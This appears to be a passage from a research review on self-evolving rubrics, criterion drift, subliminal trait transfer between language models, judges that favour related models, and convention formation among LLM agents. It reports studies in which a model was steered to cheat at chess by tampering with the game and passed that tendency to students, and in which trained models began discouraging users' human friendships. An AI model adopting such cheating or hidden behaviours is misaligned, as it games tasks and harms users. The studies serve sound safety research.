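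The prompt that Li and colleagues wrote for the model recommends a "dealbreaker" criterion that states the answer to a mathematics question, with a weight such as 0.8, and the rubric already had one at step 100. They nevertheless present such criteria as a discovery the model made in training. Training probably did encourage the habit, since the share of criteria containing specific values rose from 6.9 to 19.3 per cent. But if the model had calculated the wrong area, its rubric would have rewarded it.

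### Did the rubrics make a better model?

The model trained on EvoLM's rubrics averaged 69.3 across twelve benchmarks. The same model averaged 67.5 when trained on rubrics from an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, and 66.7 when trained on rubrics from OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1. Both leads come entirely from two programming benchmarks. On the other ten, the model trained on EvoLM's rubrics averaged 0.2 points less than the one trained on the untrained copy's rubrics and about the same as the one trained on GPT-4.1's. On AlpacaEval, the only benchmark of open-ended writing, it scored 42.2, while the other two scored 45.9 and 45.5. This is disappointing because developers need rubrics most for open-ended writing.

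The benchmark average also seems to be a poor measure of rubric quality. In a variant with a simpler reward and no format score, only 23 per cent of the rubrics were valid by the end, yet the model averaged 69.5 on the benchmarks.

A more direct test compared the rubrics with ones written by experts for HealthBench, a collection of medical questions. EvoLM's rubrics ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the experts' rubrics 58.4 per cent of the time, up from 53.0 per cent for the untrained model's rubrics. Random guessing would match the experts' order 50 per cent of the time.

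Chen and colleagues repeated EvoLM's training and found that its rubrics eventually became worse at distinguishing between its answers. Until step 800, all eight answers received the same score in 27 to 32 per cent of groups, but by step 1,000 this happened in 44 per cent. Their own system, RACE (October 2026), replaces the fixed 50-step phases. It switches to rubric training when high-scoring ties persist, and back when the rubrics stop improving. The model learns from groups in which the scores differ. When the scores tie, RACE skips the group if the answers are nearly identical, and otherwise saves two of them for training the rubrics.

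RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and its tie rate stayed at about 22 to 25 per cent late in training. But it uses the old rubric to label its pairs, treating the highest-scoring answer as better and the lowest-scoring one as worse. It then rewards the new rubric for widening the gap between their scores, which was very small under the old rubric. If the old rubric had ranked the wrong answer first, RACE would reinforce the error.

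### Checking criteria against known answers or expert rubrics

A criterion can separate two answers but favour the wrong one. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, February 2026) uses an answer key to check for this. In its system, RLCER, one model solves mathematics problems and writes criteria for the reasoning, such as avoiding needless detours. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer.

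Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. A criterion met by three correct attempts and one incorrect attempt has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and counts, while one met by two of each has a correlation of 0 and gets no credit.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLCER scored 37.5 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 34.8 per cent when trained on final answers alone. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied. Sheng and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for meeting the reasoning criteria, not for correct answers. Accuracy still rose, whereas random rewards brought no improvement, so the criteria contained useful information. But the answer key was still used to decide which criteria counted, so the model was learning indirectly from the correct answers.

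Most writing has no answer key, so Ding and colleagues used expert rubrics instead. In EvoRubrics (June 2026), a policy and a rubric generator share one underlying model but have separate sets of added parameters. At each step, a judge scores several answers with several rubrics. An answer's reward is its average score, while a rubric's reward gives equal weight to four qualities:

- how widely it spreads the answers' scores,
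- how much its criteria differ from one another,
- how closely it resembles the expert rubric, and
- how much answers improve, according to the expert rubric, when the policy revises them with its help.

The design is adversarial in that the generator gains by finding differences between answers, which the policy then learns to remove. Ding and colleagues also tested a version without the expert rubrics. It dropped the resemblance score and measured improvement with the generator's own rubric. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

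| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | RaR-Medicine (medical questions) | MT-Bench (conversation, first turn) | FollowBench (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Warm-up on another model's answers | 13.0 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Warm-up, then fixed expert rubrics | 15.8 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Warm-up, then EvoRubrics | 20.8 | 16.4 | 7.7 | 53.9 |
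| Warm-up, then EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 18.9 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 34.5 |

Without the expert rubrics, the model kept most of its gain on HealthBench, which supplied its training questions, but did worse than the warmed-up model on everything else. Training on fixed expert rubrics caused similar declines, so human-written criteria alone don't prevent them. Combining expert rubrics with model-written criteria worked best, although the researchers ran each experiment only once.

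### One criterion, from proposal to retirement

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) used no answer key and, in its main experiment, no expert rubrics. Before training, the initial model writes two to eight base criteria for each question, and these never change. During training, the model adds further criteria, and a memory stores up to ten of them for each question. One of the questions was "I am a diabetic on insulin. How do I store it?"

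1. **Proposal.** The base criteria cover refrigeration, a general 28-day limit for opened insulin, and avoiding heat and sunlight. The model writes eight answers, one of which mentions that a type called insulin degludec keeps for up to 56 days at room temperature. It then looks for differences that the existing criteria miss, and proposes 7 points for giving the storage times of particular types.
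2. **Verification.** A frozen copy of the initial model rejects criteria that are false, redundant, trivial or impossible to check, or that make irrelevant demands about length or style.
3. **Comparison.** The model writes four batches of criteria in all, and a frozen grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scores the eight answers with each batch. A batch qualifies if its scores differ between answers and have a correlation above 0.2 with the average of the other batches.
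4. **Admission.** Only the qualifying batch that agrees best with the others enters the memory. If the memory is full, the oldest criteria drop out.
5. **Retention or retirement.** When the question comes up again, the grader applies the stored criteria to eight new answers. If six of them give type-specific storage times, the criterion stays. If all eight do, the system deletes it. If none do, it stays in the memory but doesn't affect that round's rewards.

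Deleting a criterion makes room for new ones, but it also removes the reward for meeting it. The base criteria reward only the general 28-day rule, so unless the model proposes the deleted criterion again, it could stop mentioning the exceptions. Agreement between batches is weak evidence that a criterion is right, because the same model wrote all four.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 45.1 on HealthBench, compared with 39.5 for a similar system whose rubric writer received no training. In a blind comparison on 50 medical questions, human annotators preferred its answers overall on 42 per cent of questions and the other system's on 28 per cent. On factual correctness the figures were closer, at 40 and 38 per cent.

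### What stays fixed

| System | What changes | What is held fixed | External anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCER, by Sheng and colleagues | One model that solves problems and writes criteria | The model that checks the criteria, and the rule for counting them | Known answers, which reward solutions and select criteria |
| EvoLM, by Li and colleagues | One model that writes answers and rubrics | The judge, and the rule that newer answers are better | None during training |
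| EvoRubric, by Guan and colleagues | One model that writes answers and criteria, and the memory | Base criteria, verifier, grader and admission rules | None in the main version; expert base criteria in a variant |
| EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues | The policy and the rubric generator | The judge and the expert rubrics | Expert rubrics; none in the version without them |
| RACE, by Chen and colleagues | One model that writes answers and rubrics, and the length of each phase | The judge and the reward formulas | None during training |

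Li and colleagues say that EvoLM enables self-improvement "without external supervision". This is true in the narrow sense that nobody labels its answers during training. But the reward for every rubric depends on a judge that never changes, and people wrote the prompt describing a good rubric. Earlier training had also given Qwen3-8B its own standard. The researchers compared about twenty variants on benchmarks, most of which have known answers. If they used those scores to choose the main version, part of its small lead may come from that selection.

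The version of EvoRubrics without expert rubrics also relied on outside models, using answers from DeepSeek-R1 for its warm-up and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 as its judge. In all these designs, people mostly set the standard in advance by choosing the models, prompts and rules. None of the systems shows a group's reactions keeping a standard in place, because the judge does not respond to how others judge.

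### Criterion drift

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (August 2026), Shan and Shao warn that updating rubrics and policies together risks "feedback loops, criterion drift, and evaluator dependence". Criterion drift means that the criteria gradually stop measuring what they were meant to measure. Shan and Shao don't measure the risk.

Guan and colleagues came closest to measuring it. In their study, three annotators checked the memory's criteria for 20 medical questions after each of four passes through the training data.

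| Invalid criteria in the memory | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the frozen verifier | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without it | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

The verifier helped a great deal, even though it agreed with the annotators only 78.5 per cent of the time. The share of invalid criteria still rose in both versions, but with the verifier only 8 of 157 criteria were invalid at the end. The problem was hardly visible in the HealthBench scores, where the version without a verifier scored 43.1, compared with 34.2 for the original model. On a second medical benchmark, however, that version scored 47.8, below the original model's 49.3.

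Some of EvoLM's sample rubrics may also have drifted from what users asked for, although Li and colleagues present them as improvements. One user asked for help understanding a constant sense of dread. At step 100, the heaviest criterion was an accurate explanation of dread. By step 1,000, 60 per cent of the weight was on coping strategies, which the user hadn't asked for. Another user asked for a 500-word article. The early rubric gave the word count a tenth of the weight, but the final one omitted length. A small judge probably can't count words reliably, so that criterion may have done little to separate answers. Two examples can't establish a trend, but they suggest that rubrics may drift towards whatever the judge can check easily.

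Ding and colleagues report that their version without expert rubrics drifted towards safety, with 53.8 per cent accuracy on safety comparisons, compared with 28.8 per cent for the original model. They attribute this to the medical training data. The model had already scored 57.5 per cent after the warm-up, before it had learned from any rubrics, so co-evolution is unlikely to be the cause.

To detect drift, researchers need to keep the answers the same while the criteria change. Before training, they could have experts rank several answers to each question and keep the rankings out of the training loop, as Zhou did with the known answers in arithmetic. Some pairs should compare a long, polished answer that contains a serious error with a short, correct one. At each training checkpoint, the model would write rubrics for the same questions, and the same judge would apply them to the same answers.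 The rubrics' agreement with the experts should hold steady or rise if they were only becoming more precise, but would fall if they were drifting, even while the model's rewards for its own new answers kept rising.

Researchers could also test EvoLM's assumption that newer answers are better by labeling the older answer as better in one run and picking the label at random in another. If the rubrics still came to agree with experts, the improvement would come from what the model already knew. If the rubrics followed the labels instead, the loop could refine a bad standard as easily as a good one. Repeating each run several times would show whether the criteria always end up the same, which is one of the three tests for a norm.

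## Experiments on how standards pass from one model to another

After a developer retires a model, its habits of judgement could survive in outputs that developers use to train another model, in public text that later models learn from, or in records that agents leave for one another. Researchers have tested all three routes, but mostly with traits that have little to do with evaluation, such as a preference for owls.

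### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A teacher model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it to love cats.
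2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that students based on GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models reliably picked up such preferences. A small Qwen model did so for only four animals. Teacher and student also had to share a base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

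Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that had been told to love wolves. In the best setting with Qwen's default system prompt, 50.4 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Without that prompt, which the student had seen throughout training, the figure was only 12.9 per cent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. When the researchers trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the results with GPT models also depended on LoRA.

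Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal layout can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which then affects what it says about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. A student with a different layout would not learn the shift from the same numbers. A shared base may not always be necessary, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

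Behaviours and skills can pass this way as well as simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess program where the only way to win was to tamper with the game. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone. In another experiment, a student learned from ordinary text. A teacher good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on its answers raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 per cent.

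Student models copy their teachers imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes moved further towards a related colour than towards their teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out the more basic problem that most tests use teachers that like something, so the results can't show whether the student has learned to like it or only to mention it. For an evaluation standard, the corresponding distinction is between penalising padding and only talking about it.

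### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In all those experiments, the student imitated its teacher's writing. An AI judge usually gives the student only scores or choices to learn from. Two studies tested whether these alone can pass on a trait.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal. The researchers calculated how much this instruction raised the probability the judge gave each list, then labelled the list with the largest increase "preferred" and the one with the smallest "rejected". Training on these labels made the student favour the judge's animal more, and training on swapped labels made it favour the animal less. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. In some cases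 it grew when the trained student wrote new lists and the judge labelled those too.

Each of these labels contains a single bit of information, but the researchers had isolated the effect of the judge's bias by comparing the biased judge with a neutral version. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) instead used the judge's full score, as developers normally would. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and an algorithm like DeepSeek's reinforced the lists that scored best within each group of eight. Kim and Choi then compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals. They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animals. Two were unusable, and in 17 the student moved detectably towards its judge's favourite.

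The preference passed through biases in the judges' scores. A judge told to love elephants gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with "elephant". Training a student to produce such words can also make it more likely to produce the animal's name, because the same parameters produce both. When judges scored numbers, they slightly favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on their animal. In two combinations, Kim and Choi replaced each judge's scores with the average of both judges' scores. The students changed as much as before, but the preference no longer passed to them.

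The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by a factor of about 1.07, so if one student were equally likely to name either animal, the other would favour one of them by about 52 to 48. The answers the students gave changed in only two combinations. Judges built on another company's model produced no detectable transfer, and neither did larger judges from the student's own family. These judges also favoured certain strings because of their animal, but not the strings that would have influenced this student.

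Most of the judge's bias about number size remained when its instruction changed from "love" to "hate" for the animal. Much of the signal in the scores therefore came from the animal being mentioned in the prompt, whichever attitude the judge was told to take. Judges told to value harshness made a Qwen student describe itself as harsher, but its implied choices changed by less than a percentage point. In two of the twelve combinations that tested manners such as harshness, the student ended up further from what its judge liked.

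The main experiments in both studies also scored each text by the probability that the "judge" model would have written it, rather than asking the judge for a verdict. An AI judge that reads a rubric and gives a mark out of five might pass on less, because rounding to a whole mark would hide many small differences. Magistrali and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of judges that write their choices.

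### Judges that favour their relatives' students

Developers often use one strong model both to write training examples and to judge the models trained on them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates those models' scores. The problem resembles self-preference, except that the judge favours a different model trained on examples the judge wrote.

They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, and trained separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. They then had the original three models judge the students against one another. To measure leakage between two judges, they compared how often each student won under its own teacher with how often it won under the other one:

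excess = (wins under own teacher − average) / average

Here the average is taken over the two judges, and the leakage score is the mean excess for the two students. Suppose each student wins 60 per cent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 per cent when the other does. The average is 50, so the leakage score is 20 per cent. These are the results for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

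| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for whether a standard can persist beyond the model that first held it. A Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The judge favoured the new model nearly as much as one trained directly on its answers, though two steps are too few to show how long the effect would last.

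A score near zero doesn't prove that judges are fair. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama was −0.1 per cent with Mistral students and 1.7 per cent with Qwen students. If both judges favoured the same style, they would favour the same student, and the score would not show this bias.

Style seems to explain part of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, although a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. Asking a judge whether it is scoring its own student would therefore achieve little. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of human judgements reduced one measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

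Leakage was also much weaker, at 5.2 per cent, when the student learned from the related model's choices between answers than when it copied that model's answers. This evidence suggests that, for developers who want a judge's verdicts to remain informative, which model wrote the training examples matters more than which model ranked them.

### Text that later models learn from

Models also generate a great deal of published text, and later models learn from it. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety that can result when models train on other models' outputs. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares model collapse with iterated learning, in which each person in a chain learns a language from the previous person's attempts.

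Researchers fine-tuned a model on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 more, and used those to train the next generation, for ten generations. Every generation started from the same base model, so traits could pass from one to the next only through the text. Without filtering, rare constructions disappeared first and irregular English verb forms fell by 42.7 per cent, and by the end the models were writing "wringed" and "swimmed".

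Five runs with different random seeds also became more alike. The average divergence between them, which would be 0 if their language were identical, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Both figures are low, so the runs were never far apart. Runs that began with different kinds of text give stronger evidence of convergence. One set began with ordinary writing and another with artificial, perfectly regular sentences. On a measure of how consistently similar meanings go with similar sentence structures, the first set fell from 0.41 to 0.31 and the second from 0.52 to 0.33.

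Convergence of this kind suggests that the models share a built-in bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model prefers regular verbs 90 per cent of the time. If a share x of the verbs in its training text are regular, it writes regular verbs at a rate of

0.8 × x + 0.2 × 0.9

One chain starts with 10 per cent regular verbs and another with 50 per cent. After ten generations they reach 81 and 86 per cent, because each generation adds a little of the same preference and keeps a little less of the chain's starting mix. With a norm, starting differences tend to grow instead, as they did between groups with different starting majorities in the earlier model of peer pressure.

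Different endpoints aren't proof of a norm either. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, each time working only from the previous version. When the models always chose the most probable next word, most chains soon began to loop. One Qwen model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while a Llama model settled on other wordings. The loops depended on the model and the starting sentence, even though no model was responding to another's output.

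Guo and colleagues measured language rather than evaluation, but they found that an evaluator can change where a chain ends up. In one version, a larger model scored each generation's passages on how well they conveyed information, and the researchers kept the best 70 per cent. The measure of consistent structure ended at 0.48, compared with 0.31 without filtering and 0.33 when they discarded 30 per cent at random. The evaluator never learned from the text it judged, so its standard could not drift. If developers trained each new judge on its predecessor's verdicts, the judges might drift towards their base model's preferences, whatever rubric people had started with. This is a guess, which the researchers did not test.

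Public text can also describe how AI systems behave, and a model may absorb such a description without showing it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. After this training alone, the models did neither. But when the researchers then trained the models only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began telling users to let friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of responses.

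A model could also combine links from separate documents. A second set described a different character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. A model that had read both sets, and then learned only the rubber-duck style, recommended whisky in 64 per cent of responses, although no document mentioned both that style and whisky. Articles about an AI reviewer that writes politely and overlooks statistical errors could conceivably lead a model to link those habits in the same way. A developer who tested the model before teaching it to be polite would not detect the problem.

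### Notes that agents leave for one another

A record can also carry something forward without training, if agents consult it each time they start work. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents a shared text store and the ability to message one another. The agents ran on Kimi and Gemini models, with Claude as the third in half of the runs. They started each of 100 cycles with no memory. Jones and Hauert told them only that they were curious and creative, and that they should "explore and play" and continue their work.

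Letters and digits in the store's older entries gradually turned to nonsense, and each entry disappeared after about 16 cycles. Text lasted longer only if an agent read it and wrote it down again. In all ten runs, the agents maintained long, connected bodies of writing. Some invented names lasted almost the entire run. Jones and Hauert counted a term as persistent only if it spanned at least 20 cycles, appeared at least ten times and was never absent for more than ten cycles in a row.

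Some habits appeared in every run. For example, the agents began naming entries after the current cycle, almost certainly because their instructions gave its number. Anagnou and Salge would call this environmental scaffolding. Other details differed between runs, such as a place called Aetheria in one and a "Ghost-Orchard" in another. These names look more like local culture, but Jones and Hauert deliberately picked out terms that occurred in only one run, and any groups of agents that invent names will tend to invent different ones.

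The experiment's design doesn't show that the agents enforced these traditions. An agent that ignored Aetheria would have lost nothing, and the others may have kept using the name simply because models tend to continue what they read. Jones and Hauert also did not vary the rate of decay, so they can't say whether it encouraged the agents to maintain the store. They do show that a group can keep using a term without the same agents surviving or remembering anything. A shared file of grading decisions could plausibly preserve a standard in the same way, but these agents had no work to grade.

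### Where evaluation comes in

| Studies | What passed on | Part played by evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues; Blank and colleagues; Dubiński and colleagues | Preferences, skills and a tendency to cheat | None; the student imitated a teacher |
| Magistrali and colleagues; Kim and Choi | Mostly a leaning towards an animal | A judge's scores were the carrier |
| Li and colleagues | A way of writing | A related judge rewarded it |
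| Guo and colleagues | Features of language | Only in runs with a fixed outside evaluator |
| Hahm and colleagues | Hidden links between behaviours | None |
| Jones and Hauert | Names, phrases and ways of storing text | None |

Only the studies of judges' scores and of preference leakage deal directly with evaluation, and in both the students wrote while other models judged. To show that a standard had passed from teacher to student, researchers would have to make the student a judge. They could give a teacher an unusual standard, such as marking down correct code that lacks comments, train a student on the teacher's verdicts or writing, and have the student grade a fixed set of programs. If each student then taught the next for several generations, in chains that each started with a different unusual standard, the grades would show whether the chains stayed different or returned to the base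 model's standard.

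## Simulated groups of AI agents that form norms

In experiments where several agents respond to one another, researchers can watch a shared behaviour form, disturb it and see whether it survives. Most of these experiments are simple games played for points. The groups usually agree quickly, but it is harder to tell why they keep agreeing.

### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied groups of 24 agents running on the same language model. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes both players' letters and the points from its last five rounds, along with the goal of getting a high score. The prompt describes a two-player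 game and never mentions a group, so it offers no reward for agreement among all 24 agents.

To see what an agent should do, suppose there are only two letters, Q and M, and the next partner will choose Q with probability p. The agent can expect to earn

Q: 100 × p − 50 × (1 − p) = 150p − 50

M: 100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 100 − 150p

The two expected scores are equal when p is 1/2, so the agent should choose whichever letter it thinks more than half of its partners use. If three of its last five partners chose Q, and it therefore expects a 60% chance that the next one will, choosing Q earns 40 points on average and choosing M earns 10. The earlier model of peer pressure has the same break-even point when w is 1, where only agreement with peers is rewarded. The game has no external anchor, because no letter is correct.

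Ashery and colleagues tried four models, and groups settled on a single letter with all of them. Reaching agreement took about 15 rounds of the whole population with three of the models and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. A simple program with no language model reaches agreement along much the same curve, so this game takes very little intelligence.

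When the only options were the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 51 per cent of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups of such agents settled on M, a result that Ashery and colleagues call a collective bias.

The data on Llama 3.1 show where the bias comes from. After two rounds, an agent is usually in one of eight memory states. In four of them, its two partners chose different letters, so the points give it no reason to prefer either. The model chose M an average of 62 per cent of the time in these tied states, compared with 50 per cent in the other four. The bias therefore arises almost entirely from the ties. Once a few agents lean towards M, their partners see it more often and copy it. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not reveal the problem.

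The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. Forty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time.

### How a minority overturns a convention

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that already agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. They counted how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

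| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Ashery and colleagues report in their supplement that Llama 3.1 groups that began in agreement on Q abandoned it without outside pressure. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two-thirds of the members were committed to Q. In experiments with people, the tipping point has been about 25 per cent.

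A committed fifth of a group can win over the rest even though each agent's break-even point is a half, because that half refers to the agent's recent partners, and these vary by chance. With 5 committed agents among 24, about 7 per cent of the others will have met committed agents in at least three of their last five rounds. These agents then switch to the new letter, which makes it more common for everyone else. In a large group whose members always followed the majority of their last five partners, a committed share of about one in six would be enough to convert the rest. Claude's result is close to that. The Llama results are scattered widely around it, presumably because those models don't treat the two letters alike.

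### Large groups and fixed outcomes

In October 2025, much the same team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues) varied the number of agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Each group chose between two words, such as "short" and "tall". As groups grew, one of the words won a larger share of the runs, and above a certain size it won every run that reached agreement. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", while a Qwen model with "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000.

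To simulate 10,000 agents without running them live, the researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word in each possible memory state, and a program then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. This was feasible because an agent with two words and a five-round memory can be in only 1,365 memory states. They checked the method on a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 with a three-round memory. The extracted probabilities differed significantly from the live model's behaviour in 4 of 64 states, which is about what chance would produce. Small simulated groups also gave nearly the same results as small live ones. The method seems sound for this game, but it would not work for agents that write to one another freely, because they could be in far too many states to list.

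A few early matches can decide what a small group chooses, but in a large group luck averages out and the model's slight leanings decide the result. As groups of GPT-4o agents grew, the share that chose "African" over "White" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent. A group can also choose the opposite of what its agents prefer individually. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

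This result affects whether such conventions count as norms under Anagnou and Salge's definition. The groups clearly develop a regular behaviour. Small groups also meet the requirement of multiple equilibria, since identical groups end up with different words. Groups above the threshold do not meet it, because every run ends the same way.

However, the outcome is fixed only for groups that start with empty memories. Flint and colleagues also analysed an infinitely large group, in which the share of agents in memory state k, written x_k, changes at the rate

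−x_k + the sum over all i and j of x_i × x_j × P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Agreement on a word is stable if small disturbances to it die out. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable for all eleven word pairs. A large GPT-4o group would therefore always reach the same word from a fresh start, but it would keep the other word if it had somehow inherited it. Two groups with different histories could hold different conventions indefinitely, much as Young's Indian villages did.

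The maintenance test is harder to apply. Both agents lose points when they mismatch, so members do affect one another's stakes. But no agent decides to impose that loss, and the agent that followed the convention loses as much as the one that didn't. Removing the agents' memories of past partners comes closest to cutting them off from one another.

### Memory and who meets whom

In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of ten agents choose among ten invented labels. When the prompts contained no record of partners' choices, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. When they contained the last three or ten rounds, all 90 runs reached agreement at least briefly. The comparison shows that these groups needed a record of past choices to form a convention. It doesn't show what keeps a convention going,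 because the agents without a record never formed one.

Some groups also reached agreement but then lost it. Groups of Qwen2.5-14B ended in agreement in only 6 of 18 runs, while groups of the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions did so in all 18. With the longer memory, the 14-billion-parameter groups ended in agreement in one of nine runs.

Other experiments restrict which agents can meet. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight different networks, where each agent could play only with its three neighbours. Any two agents in the decentralised networks were a few steps apart, while the centralised networks contained clusters with few links between them. The table covers the shortest and longest of the three memory lengths they tried. Each run in the table lasted 1,600 rounds,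 with one pair playing per round.

| Network | Rounds remembered | Success rate at the end | Rounds until the group settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A group counts as settled once its number of surviving letters no longer noticeably exceeds the final number, which can be more than one. The centralised groups with long memories settled fastest because each cluster quickly fixed on its own letter. Agents inside a cluster matched nearly all the time, while those linking two clusters matched less often because they kept meeting partners that used different letters. Measuring agreement only between neighbours would not have revealed the division between clusters.

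The agents' choices were close to the break-even calculation. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that the simple rule "choose what partners have been choosing" predicted the agents' choices better than "choose what has earned you the most". When they showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, those models made the same choice as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. Different models can evidently make very similar single decisions. Ashery and colleagues' groups may have behaved so differently because small differences accumulate over many rounds.

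Developers who run many agents often decide which ones talk to each other, and this can split a group. In mixed groups of four models, Saab and Abdallah paired only agents whose current preferences were similar, and 21 of 189 runs ended in agreement. Shuffling the partners among the same active agents raised this to 31, and spreading the same number of conversations evenly over the whole group raised it to 78. Being left out of conversations therefore reduced agreement more than meeting only like-minded partners did.

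### Groups that can punish

In the naming game, no agent gains by breaking the convention. Norms are harder to maintain when agents can gain by cheating, and several researchers have given agents a way to punish it.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them act as donors and may give any amount to their partner, who receives double. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't return the favour. The donor sees what the recipient gave last time, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This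 continues for ten generations.

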